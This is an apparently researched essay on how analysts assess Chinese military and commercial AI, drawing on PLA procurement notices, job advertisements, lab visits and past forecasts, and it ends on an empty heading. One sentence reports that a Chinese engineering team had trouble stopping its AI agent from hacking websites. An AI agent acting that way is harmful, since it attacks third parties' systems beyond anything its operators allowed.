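Chinese leaders want the PLA to undergo "intelligentization" (智能化), which means using AI and related technologies in warfare. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has published no official guidance on how such warfare should work and defines it vaguely. PLA procurement notices are more specific, because a unit seeking bids has to describe what it needs clearly enough for a company to name a price. This makes a notice good evidence that the unit wants what it describes.

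CSET has studied these notices for years. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) covers contracts awarded in 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers the winners of later contracts, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers the requests that come before a contract.

| Study | Period | AI-related documents | How CSET selected them |
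|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | April–November 2020 | 343 contract awards | 14 keywords, then removal of false matches |
| McFaul and colleagues | January 2023–December 2024 | 2,857 contract awards | Hundreds of keywords and a language model, with a person settling disagreements |
| Probasco and colleagues | January 2023–December 2024 | More than 9,000 requests | Keywords and a language model, then a close reading of a large subset |

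For the 2021 study, the researchers searched the names of 18,354 public equipment contracts for words such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning". They discarded 180 of the 523 matches, including some in which "learning" referred to military education. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public contracts. The researchers sorted them into seven uses, including intelligent or autonomous vehicles (121 contracts), intelligence and surveillance (63), maintenance and logistics (38), and information and electronic warfare (29).

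"The PLA" is a loose description of these buyers. Its service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. State-owned defence companies awarded most of the rest, and what they bought may end up in a weapon for the PLA, a product for export or their own factories. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, only 232 of the 343 AI contracts named an end user.

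McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related contract, and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three quarters of these were companies that didn't report any state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. The classification relies on what companies disclose about their owners, so some companies counted as non-state may have ties to the state that they don't mention.

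Probasco and colleagues found requests for AI in every field they examined. PLA units asked for software to help commanders choose targets, sensors to detect American ships and submarines, tools for making and spotting deepfakes, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most requests had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. The researchers infer that the PLA is experimenting with prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and they say they have no information on how well any of the systems perform.

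### Why the counts don't add up to a trend

Fedasiuk and colleagues found an average of 43 AI contracts a month in 2020, and McFaul and colleagues found 119 a month in 2023–2024. The later study used far more keywords and a broader definition, which covers any contract that may involve data collection or processing. Many such contracts have little to do with AI as most people understand it, so the two counts don't establish that the PLA's purchases of AI nearly tripled.

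The comparison within the later study is better because the method stays the same. CSET counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16 percent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its procurement of AI. That may be right, but the numbers would also rise if units published more contracts or if suppliers began to describe the same products as "intelligent".

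A unit may publish a notice of its intentions and later a tender for the same project, and some awards never become public. The totals of 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards therefore also don't show that two thirds of the requests failed.

Estimates of spending are even less reliable. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They found that 1.9 percent of contracts concerned AI and applied that share to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. This assumes that an AI contract is worth as much as the average item in that budget, which also pays for warships and aircraft. But the public AI contracts that listed a price averaged only $240,000. At that price, all 343 would have cost about $82 million, or $123 million over a full year, which is one-thirteenth of the estimate. The researchers call $1.6 billion a floor because the most expensive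 AI projects are probably classified. Spending may exceed that amount, but this calculation alone doesn't show that.

Newspapers then overstated what the study showed. The South China Morning Post ran a headline suggesting that the Chinese military might have an edge over the United States in AI, although the study compared spending and had no data on whose systems worked better. The newspaper also reported that only 22 of the 273 suppliers were free of American restrictions, but CSET had found that those 22, or 8 percent, were the only ones named in American export controls and sanctions.

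### From a request to a headline

More recent procurement notices mention DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months had called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, said it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The two reports are not independent, because Reuters received the Jamestown Foundation's findings in advance. Reuters also couldn't verify all the tenders.

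McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several military procurement requests in detail. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, that could connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In May a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which it couldn't legally import, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. That request shows that some PLA units want American chips, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. It doesn't show how many chips those units have, and McFaul and Bresnick say that they can't assess the scale.

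They are less careful to distinguish what the PLA has requested from what it has. Their evidence consists of requests, but they conclude from it that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models and deploying them for military uses. They wrote the article in April 2026, when a House committee was about to consider new restrictions on chip exports, and argued for stronger ones. Their documents support only the claim that PLA units have wanted these models for a wide range of tasks and have published tenders to get them.

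*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a summary of the House committees' November 2026 report, also presents a request as use. Its headline states that the military uses AI, but the procurement records it cites show that the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, most recently in August. The visits are evidence of contact, but the committees didn't disclose what the visitors discussed.

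A military unit that wants an open-weight model may have little trouble getting one, since any unit with suitable computers can download DeepSeek's weights for free. It is harder to connect the model to military data, protect it from attack and persuade officers to trust it. A tender describes the result the unit hopes for, not whether the software still worked when the enemy jammed communications or whether anyone used it after the demonstration.

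### What classified purchases leave out

CSET's records for 2020 allow a rough estimate of how much outsiders miss. A quarter of the 66,207 procurement notices were marked confidential or secret, so their contents weren't public. The PLA classified only 12 percent of contract awards but 52 percent of the notices setting out technical requirements, the type it classified most often. Those notices are among the best evidence of what it wants next.

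The largest projects may not appear in such a database. That would explain why the public contracts are so small and why the 2026 study found no major weapons. The 2,090 contracts from 2023–2024 that listed a value totaled $535.5 million, while China's military spending over those two years was at least several hundred billion dollars.

Public notices are therefore a biased sample of what the PLA buys, with too many small, commercial, quickly delivered products and too few large or secret ones. The 121 vehicle contracts of 2020 may mean that the PLA cared most about drones, or only that drones are easy to buy openly. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by technology or military task, mainly because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks at once. Such a count would also have ranked the PLA's priorities more precisely than an unrepresentative sample allows.

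Even the public records are incomplete and hard to check. In 2020 the PLA replaced some passages with rows of the letter X. CSET released the data behind its 2021 study, so other researchers can repeat the count. But the requests in its 2026 study are no longer online, and CSET quotes them without citing the individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers have to trust its account.

### Reading the PLA's complaints about itself

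Tenders leave out performance, so outsiders look for Chinese experts who write about it. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. They worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, weak standards and testing, insecure networks, and AI systems that commanders couldn't trust. Many thought the PLA was behind the American military.

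These complaints are more believable than boasts would be, because the authors were writing for other Chinese specialists and risked trouble by criticising the PLA. That risk may also have led them to play down or omit the worst problems. Other motives encourage exaggeration. A researcher who wants money for better sensors has a reason to describe the existing ones as inadequate, and an officer who wants reform has a reason to describe the American military as far ahead. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

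Because open criticism can damage an author's career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA was weak in it. This is sensible when authors have to be indirect, but it will sometimes count an ordinary proposal for improvement as an admission of failure. Some of the complaints concern problems that all militaries have, which Bresnick carefully separates from problems specific to China.

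Academic authors outside the PLA have little access to secret systems, and even PLA researchers may not have heard of the latest ones or may not be allowed to discuss them. The articles are also old by the standards of AI. Almost all appeared before ChatGPT, and certainly before PLA units began asking for DeepSeek. A complaint from 2021 about a shortage of military data may still be valid, since new language models don't supply radar recordings, but one about software that can't summarise documents would be out of date.

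A complaint deserves more weight when its author has worked with the system, names a specific fault and has nothing to sell, and when other evidence agrees. For example, Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The many tenders for such aids fit that view. They fit less well with the position that AI can't replace commanders, which the PLA's own newspaper has maintained for years, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Human command is an aim, and neither the newspaper nor the tenders can establish how far officers will defer to the software in a crisis, because that depends on how the systems work in use.

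Direct evidence of how the PLA performs has to come from people who have seen it operate, because tenders don't contain it. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on interviews with military personnel and officials from the United States, Japan, India, Taiwan and elsewhere, who described firsthand their encounters with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. But AI is harder to observe than seamanship. A pilot who encounters a Chinese drone can describe how it flew without knowing whether software or a person on the ground was controlling it.

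## Combining methods and pairing specialists

Many questions about Chinese AI require more than one kind of evidence or expertise. For example, a pilot who sees a Chinese drone needs an engineer to explain how software might have flown it, and the engineer needs the pilot's description. Analysts usually address this by triangulating, which means checking a conclusion against several kinds of evidence whose errors have different causes. But they often collect several sources without asking whether all of them could be wrong for the same reason.

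### When agreement counts

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese laboratory trained its newest model entirely on Huawei chips. Three news sites then report that it did. From experience, the analyst expects a site like these to publish such a story 60 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. Each independent report therefore triples the odds:

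new odds = old odds × 3 × 3 × 3

The odds rise from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87 percent. But if all three sites copied one press release, the analyst has only one piece of evidence. In the table, the press release is assumed to be as reliable as one site's own reporting.

| Origin of the three reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate investigations | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| One investigation and two copies of a press release | 9 to 4 | 69% |
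| Three copies of a press release | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Averaging estimates works in a similar way. Suppose n analysts estimate how many months China is behind, each with a typical error of s months, and the correlation between any two analysts' errors is ρ (rho). Then

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If each analyst is typically wrong by three months and their errors are unrelated, averaging three estimates reduces the error to 1.7 months, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.3. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three estimates reduces the error only to 2.4 months, and averaging a hundred only to 2.1.

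Methods that look different can share an error. CAISI's tests, Epoch AI's index and Arena's votes all cover released models, so all three would understate the capabilities of a laboratory that held back its best model.

### What 1,604 job advertisements revealed

Job advertisements are useful for triangulation because a company that wants suitable applicants has to describe the work fairly accurately. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected advertisements from the careers sites of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba as of 23 June 2026, and compared some results with those for four American laboratories. According to Epoch AI, either Wu or the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 did each translation.

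Wu and colleagues say people have rarely tried this approach, but CSET had already used job advertisements to study China's demand for AI workers. Its *Summary of Assessing China's AI Workforce* maps 58,228 advertisements and looks separately at defence and surveillance employers. CSET was studying the national workforce, while Wu and colleagues were looking for clues to each company's strategy.

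They used simple rules to turn the text into numbers. An advertisement that listed several cities counted partly towards each. If an advertisement asked for a range of years of experience, they took the lower end, and if the Chinese and English text both gave a figure, they used the Chinese one. They treated advertisements for university recruitment as requiring no experience.

Under these rules, the Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years of experience and the American ones 5.5. When the researchers counted only advertisements that stated a figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years and the American one stayed the same. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from how they treated advertisements without a figure. Their notes are inconsistent about whether they counted all such advertisements as zero, or counted only those for university recruitment as zero and left out the rest.

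The advertisements also contained clues about chips. In one, ByteDance sought someone to speed up its models using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. In another, it gave priority to people who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Wu and colleagues conclude that ByteDance still uses Nvidia chips to answer users and is looking into alternatives. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but that model is probably ten to a hundred times smaller than the company's largest models. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to answer users but rarely to train large models from scratch.

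Start-ups seem to be building data centres as well as renting capacity. MiniMax was hiring people to help build its own, DeepSeek was hiring for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot wanted someone to coordinate rented and self-built computing centres.

Most of the sales and marketing jobs Z.ai advertised involved selling to businesses, whereas those at MiniMax and Moonshot were mostly in marketing. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax, the two companies whose figures the researchers give, fit this pattern. Z.ai earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own systems, while MiniMax earned about 70 percent from consumer products. MiniMax also had 16 openings in San Francisco and made 73 percent of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8 percent for Z.ai. This is good triangulation, because a company's accounts and its job advertisements are unlikely to be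 wrong for the same reason. But it wasn't a blind test, since the researchers use the accounts to explain the pattern in the advertisements.

The companies also differ in what they hope to build. DeepSeek and Moonshot were hiring mainly to improve language models and build products on them. ByteDance and Alibaba also wanted people for robotics and wearable devices, and Alibaba advertised a job developing a voice assistant for cars. Of the advertisements that gave a location, 93 percent listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63 percent listed Beijing. About 85 percent of the jobs at leading American laboratories were in San Francisco. Wu and colleagues suggest that Chinese provinces spread the industry out by subsidising local champions.

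An advertisement shows that a company wants to hire someone, but not whether it will fill the job, how many people already do that work or whether the project will succeed. Epoch AI warns that a company with no advertisements in a field may already have a team in it. DeepSeek had only 47 of the 1,604 advertisements, so the overall percentages are very weak evidence about it. Wu and colleagues don't mention having a second person classify the advertisements.

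The researchers found nothing about computing power abroad, which may be the most important omission. A month later, several specialists attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In their account, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin reports that training the most advanced Chinese models still relies largely on Nvidia-class chips accessed through partners abroad. Someone who read only the job advertisements might have concluded that Chinese laboratories get their computing power within China.

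### Counting papers and visiting laboratories

Visits can help researchers interpret counts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* combines a trip to China with figures from a database kept by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese work on AI safety. Chinese output rose from a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. The host puts the figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at anywhere from 50 to a few hundred. More complete coverage in the database could account for part of the Chinese increase, but is unlikely to account for all of such a large rise.

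Visits to Chinese AI companies cast doubt on the sharp rise in concern for safety that the papers alone might suggest. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" in spring 2026. Graylin likewise found that the leading laboratories mostly treated safety as a matter of complying with rules. Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed, but paid most attention to research institutes and universities. The paper count and the visitors' accounts are compatible if institutes and universities write most of the papers.

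Academic researchers have combined methods more formally. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) combines data on companies and universities with a questionnaire answered by 26 people working on AI in China, most of them in industry. Because the sample is small and drawn from the researchers' available contacts, it can suggest what insiders thought helped or hindered Chinese AI but can't represent the whole industry. Some of the company rankings also date from 2019.

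China Chatbot's author had travelled with a group of American and British specialists, some in AI and others in China, who wrote about their fields and spent nine days visiting companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Another member, writing in Interconnected (2026), reports that many of the core researchers they met were interns. Most were doctoral students in their mid-twenties who stayed for a year or two and had full access to data and computing power. This supports the finding from job advertisements that Chinese laboratories hire less experienced people. Both sources could still make staff look less experienced than they are, because companies may fill senior jobs through personal contacts and may send young English speakers to meet foreign guests.

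The Interconnected article links to seven other pieces by members of the group. The writers met many of the same people, often in the same room, and some helped one another. China Chatbot thanks one companion for comments on a draft and another for remembering a crucial conversation. When the eight articles agree about what a host said, their agreement is therefore closer to evidence from one source than from eight.

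The visitors could at least ask about motives, which download counts don't measure. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese open models had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Researchers at the laboratories gave practical reasons for publishing their models, such as feedback from outside developers and recognition abroad. According to Interconnected, some laboratories were thinking of keeping models above a trillion parameters closed, because hardly anyone can run them on a local machine. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to keep their models closed. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering restricting exports of advanced models. The leaders may not have known about this, or may have preferred not to discuss it with a foreign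 visitor.

Visitors also tend to see what companies want to show, and an exhibition is a poor guide to what a laboratory will release next. In July 2024 a writer for Fortune (2024) left the Shanghai conference "disenchanted" and convinced that Chinese AI still trailed Silicon Valley. It did at the time, but DeepSeek released V3 five months later.

### What each kind of specialist misses

AI specialists can judge a technical answer but may misunderstand why someone avoids a question. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, written by an AI researcher on the same spring trip, describes Chinese scientists as reluctant to discuss AI's wider effects on society. The first version attributed this to their "extreme humility". A correction on 7 May added that the scientists had also grown up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. The distinction matters because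 a scientist who seems too modest to have an opinion may have one and be too cautious to share it.

The same article praised Chinese laboratories for respecting one another. A reader who claimed to work at one of them replied that the rivalry was real and that people probably "did not want to show it to a visitor". Nobody can verify an anonymous comment, but a politics specialist would have been slower to accept the appearance of harmony.

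China specialists also make mistakes. China Chatbot's author, who had studied Chinese media and policy for years, had seen very little Chinese discussion of how to govern AI agents before one agent program, OpenClaw, became popular. On the trip, the author learned that engineers had been working on the problem for months. One team's main difficulty was stopping its agent from hacking websites. Anyone who understood how agents worked would have expected the companies to face this problem, whatever the public documents contained.

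The newsletter also makes a measurement error. AI Plus sets a 70 percent target for the penetration of smart devices, agents and similar applications. The newsletter reports doubts that China will reach it, and includes a fellow traveller's point that the most popular chatbot, Doubao, has only 345 million monthly users, or 25 percent of the population. One chatbot's share of the population can't show how close China is to the target.

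The author called the trip humbling because it showed how much China watchers still had to learn about AI. Interconnects describes coming home humbled by how much there was to learn about China.

### Fifteen China researchers on their own field

In the early 2020s, a small group interested in improving research on China interviewed 15 professional China researchers. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, mainly in the Netherlands, Denmark and Britain. The interviewers chose most of them from their own networks and admitted that their approach was unsystematic. The interviews are useful as a collection of arguments from experienced researchers, but they don't show what most China researchers believe, and no question was specifically about AI.

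Almost all the interviewees thought Chinese was important, but they disagreed about how much a researcher needs. Some wanted researchers to be able to follow a professional conversation. Others pointed out that a historian mostly has to read, while an anthropologist has to talk. One thought an advanced level unnecessary, since requiring it would prevent many people from studying China at all. Another said that people can understand existing scholarship in English, but that adding to it almost always requires Chinese.

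Many interviewees also described a rivalry between two academic traditions. People in area studies try to understand China as a whole, including its language, history and politics. People in disciplines such as political science or economics study it as one case when asking questions that also apply to other countries. According to one interviewee, area specialists consider disciplinary scholars obsessed with method and ignorant of China, while disciplinary scholars consider them unscientific. Another said that grant applications now demand so much theory that some China scholars write methodology sections they don't really believe in.

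Both sides have reasonable complaints. Researchers using advanced statistics can put a stereotype about China into numbers without testing it, and someone who knows only China can mistake a common problem for a Chinese one. Other interviewees thought the conflict was exaggerated and said that many younger scholars now combine statistical methods with knowledge of China. But learning both takes years, and research on AI adds a third subject that changes every few months.

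Hiring Chinese-speaking assistants solves less of the problem than it seems to. One interviewee called them a great help, even for researchers who speak Chinese, but most interviewees seemed sceptical about how much they help. Knowing the language is hard to separate from knowing what to ask. An assistant told to find documents about "AI safety" may follow the request exactly and return many content rules. Machine translation has the same limitation. Even good assistants can't find facts that nobody published. Pilz and colleagues had Chinese speakers on their team but still lacked chip types for many Chinese supercomputers.

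### Organising joint work

A team can avoid some of these errors by agreeing on the question before collecting evidence. For about two years, foreign observers asked where China's AI safety institute was, because the United States and Britain each had one. Triolo now thinks this may have been the wrong question. China has spread AI safety work across laboratories, universities and standards bodies, so a search for a single institute would find nothing and make the country look less active than it is.

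A team that included both kinds of specialist might have asked who tests advanced models in China and who can stop a release. Triolo partly answers both questions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and runs OpenCompass, a large system for testing other developers' models. But there is little public evidence that the lab can demand early access to companies' models or that regulators act on its results. This criticism is more precise than saying China has no safety institute.

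The next step is bilingual coding, in which readers sort passages in both languages into the same categories. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is a useful model. For that paper, Siddiqui and colleagues analyzed more than 40 American and Chinese documents in their original languages, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They compared the documents topic by topic and rated the overlap.

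The comparison found quite strong overlap on the danger of AI helping people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Overlap was only moderate on robustness, a system's ability to keep working under varied conditions, because it was unclear whether Chinese authors used the American definition. American documents were more optimistic about interpretability, the understanding of why a model gives a particular answer, while Chinese ones stressed the problem. A keyword search would have found interpretability mentioned in both and missed this difference.

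Two people should code at least some of the same passages separately, so that the team can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading when a category is rare. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 job advertisements as evidence of Chinese chips, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance alone they would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their agreement is on the 85 advertisements that neither marked. They both marked only five, and they disagreed about ten, which the team should discuss before drawing any conclusions about chips.

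Finally, both kinds of specialist should review the draft and be able to change its conclusions. For the job-advertisement study, an AI specialist could check whether a request for CUDA skills implies that a company trains models on Nvidia chips. A specialist in Chinese employment could say whether an advertisement that gives no years of experience welcomes beginners or assumes that applicants know what is customary. This information would have been useful because the average depended heavily on it.

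### Working with researchers in China

Foreign specialists who work together can still lack access to people and places in China. *Doing Fieldwork in China During and Beyond the Covid-19 Pandemic* draws on interviews and written answers collected from 21 China specialists between October 2022 and February 2023, 10 of them based abroad and 11 in China. The respondents came from the researchers' own network, and the study concerned social science rather than AI. Those in China agreed that the best way for a foreigner to do fieldwork was to join a Chinese team working on a topic that interested both sides.

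Two of the interviewees tried to study poverty alleviation, a politically sensitive government campaign. Local officials turned one away. The other joined a Chinese team with better local connections, changed the research topic to "rural revitalisation", which officials viewed more favourably, and got the interviews. The new topic may, however, have left out the questions that officials least wanted to answer.

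Chinese partners can also supply data, arrange interviews and hire local assistants. When the Chinese government commissions a project, it may help with transport and accommodation. But a foreign team that only pays Chinese colleagues to collect data risks treating them as contractors. It also loses the chance to notice things that nobody thought to put in the questionnaire.

A partner in China could explain how an AI laboratory divides its computing power or which official rules engineers take seriously. Visitors to Chinese laboratories learned some of this informally. Interconnected reports that some laboratories give 60% of their chips to research and 20% to each of the two main stages of training. Such figures almost never appear in public documents, and outsiders can't check them, so a second source inside the industry would be valuable.

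Chinese academics have mixed incentives to work with foreign partners. Some universities fund this work because it helps their rankings. But one interviewee's university ignored joint papers in annual reviews unless its own employee was the first author. Another interviewee reported that social scientists no longer received rewards for publishing in leading English-language journals, while *Nature* and *Science* had kept their prestige in the natural sciences. Collaboration may therefore be easier on technical AI work than on AI policy research.

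### Barriers on both sides

Foreign access to China has varied widely since the 1980s. In CSIS's *Doing Fieldwork in China*, two experienced researchers remember the early 2000s as probably the most productive period for exchanges and the 2010s as a decade of growing suspicion. A non-Chinese Australian interviewed for the fieldwork study, who no longer felt safe travelling to China, said that officials at county level or above became harder to interview from about 2016.

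Chinese law adds to the uncertainty. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad, and a privacy law from the same year covers personal information such as interview recordings. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that concern national security or interests. These terms are broad enough that a Chinese partner may refuse to share a harmless dataset. An interviewee in China compared the danger of choosing the wrong topic to a lottery, because nobody knew where trouble would come from.

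Western governments have made collaboration riskier too. Applicants for American federal research grants must disclose foreign funding and appointments, and a 2022 law bars members of certain foreign talent programmes from receiving such grants. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted a number of academics under its China Initiative, and several cases ended in acquittals or dropped charges. These rules address real concerns about espionage and secret payments, but they may also lead cautious universities to discourage legal projects. One interviewee said that China scholars in Germany have argued bitterly over whether to continue research in China if it means working with the Party.

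The supply of future specialists has also shrunk. The Institute of International Education counted more than 11,000 Americans studying in China in 2018–19, but fewer than 500 in 2022–23. The Modern Language Association found that enrolments in Chinese at American colleges fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2021. Students who missed a year in China during the pandemic would be starting careers as analysts by now. One of the 15 interviewees spent six months in China before getting a first interview with the people the research was about, and short visits don't allow for that.

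### Does access buy silence?

Critics often suspect that China specialists soften their work to keep their visas, contacts or Chinese partners. Several of the 15 interviewees agreed, and one said that everyone who works with China censors themselves. Another gave the example of a doctoral student who considers studying ethnic conflict in Tibet and chooses traffic regulation instead. Researchers with insecure jobs or relatives in China have more to lose than a tenured professor in Europe.

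Others rejected the charge. One told sceptics to read the academic journals, which contain plenty of findings that the Party would rather suppress. This interviewee knew of nobody who had deliberately hidden bad news, and said that bad news makes an article easier to publish. The argument is persuasive about findings that researchers already have, but weaker about topics they never chose, because a researcher who studies traffic instead of Tibet has no findings on Tibet to publish.

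Some interviewees felt pressure in the opposite direction. An editor had wanted one of them to be more critical of China than the evidence justified. Another complained that people in the West call anyone an apologist who doesn't condemn everything. This pressure doesn't correct for self-censorship, since the two can affect different people and subjects. A scholar might avoid writing about Tibet to keep a visa, but exaggerate a military threat to please an editor.

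The laboratory visits in 2026 show how access can affect what people ask. Interconnected described a suspicion that some laboratories might be using smuggled chips, but said the group "had no interest in being naughty guests" and didn't challenge its hosts. China Chatbot found formal meetings in conference rooms unsuitable for sensitive questions. Both were open about this, so readers know not to treat the lack of an answer as evidence. China Chatbot was also quite critical of its hosts, and argued that Chinese companies still imitate Silicon Valley more than they innovate.

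The suspicion of self-censorship therefore seems justified for the choice of topics and questions, and much less so for published findings. A mixed team can reduce the problem by giving sensitive subjects to members who don't need to travel. Those who do travel can list the questions they decided not to ask. Foreign researchers also have to consider the safety of partners in China, who still face the risks after the project ends.

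### Does collaboration improve accuracy?

Most of the case for collaboration rests on argument. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises a paper that calls for more cooperation between cultures on AI ethics and governance. The paper attributes part of the misunderstanding between East and West to language, and lists distance and immigration restrictions among the other barriers. These points are sensible, but they don't measure how many mistakes cooperation prevents. CSIS's comparison with an "America expert" who has hardly ever visited the United States is also an argument, although a good one.

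There is better evidence that collaboration improves access. The researcher who joined a Chinese team got interviews that the other researcher was refused. Papers with both American and Chinese authors are also more likely to be among the most cited, but this may only be because successful scientists find foreign partners more easily. Even if collaboration does increase citations, they measure influence, and an influential assessment of Chinese AI can be wrong.

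The evidence on accuracy consists mainly of individual corrections, such as the change to the Interconnects article and the discovery that engineers were already working on agent safety. These cases show that specialists can catch errors that others miss, but not how often they do so, or how often members of a mixed team persuade each other of something false.

An experiment could measure whether pairing AI specialists with China specialists improves their estimates. Before a Chinese AI company published its accounts for the first time, AI specialists, China specialists and mixed teams could each estimate its revenue, foreign sales and spending on computing power. The published accounts would show whose estimates were closest. With enough companies, the experiment could also show whether mixed teams did better because they combined different knowledge or only because they had more people.

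## How sure to be, and how to say so in policy debates

Later events provide a rough check on which parts of old claims about Chinese AI were right. Some of the best-known claims overstated China's strength, and others understated it.

### "Already over" in 2021

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had recently resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". Many outlets repeated the claim, including DW in *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Chaillan then denied on LinkedIn that he had said the United States had lost. He wrote that China was already leading in AI and would be unbeatable in 15 years unless Americans woke up (the post is reproduced in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer*, 2021). That condition is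 hard to reconcile with his remark in the interview that the contest was "already over".

Chaillan's evidence mostly concerned the Pentagon. He said that officers with no experience of information technology were running technology programmes, and that some departments had cyber defences at "kindergarten level". This was first-hand evidence that the American military was slow to adopt software, and he may well have been right about that, but it wasn't evidence about China.

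The claim that China already led in AI has held up badly, at least for models. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chaillan's forecast can't be checked before 2036. Insurance Journal (2021) reported it alongside Western intelligence assessments that China would probably dominate AI and other technologies within about a decade, but those assessments are also forecasts, so they don't show that he was right.

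### "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies enough for China or someone else to get ahead. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding responded that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research and technology. Chinese developers also worked under tighter political, regulatory and economic limits. Even if new rules slowed American innovation, they wrote, China did "not appear poised to surge ahead".

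China hasn't surged ahead, and the essay's point about dependence still holds, since Chinese laboratories rely on Nvidia chips and, allegedly, on distillation. But a reader who concluded from the essay that China would stay far behind would have been wrong. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to just a few months. The essay's evidence showed where China stood in 2023, but it was a poor guide to how fast China would advance. The essay's main policy claim, that regulation wouldn't give China the lead, is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened under stricter American rules.

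### Forecasts before DeepSeek

The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*, written during Joe Biden's presidency, reported that Chinese companies were keeping up and that some believed they could overtake the American leaders. The companies had an interest in saying so, but they also knew their own work. They were right about keeping up, but by late 2026 none had overtaken the American leaders.

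DeepSeek's success in January 2025 caught many American national security officials and researchers off guard, according to The Washington Times (2025). They could have anticipated some of it by following public evidence, since DeepSeek-V2 and the detailed report on V3 had both appeared in 2024.

These cases are too few, and too famous, to show how often such claims are wrong, but they do show where to be careful. Chaillan was most believable about the Pentagon, and Toner, Xiao and Ding about the models of 2023. Problems arose when Chaillan applied his evidence to China, or when readers applied the essay's evidence to a later year.

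### Likelihood and confidence

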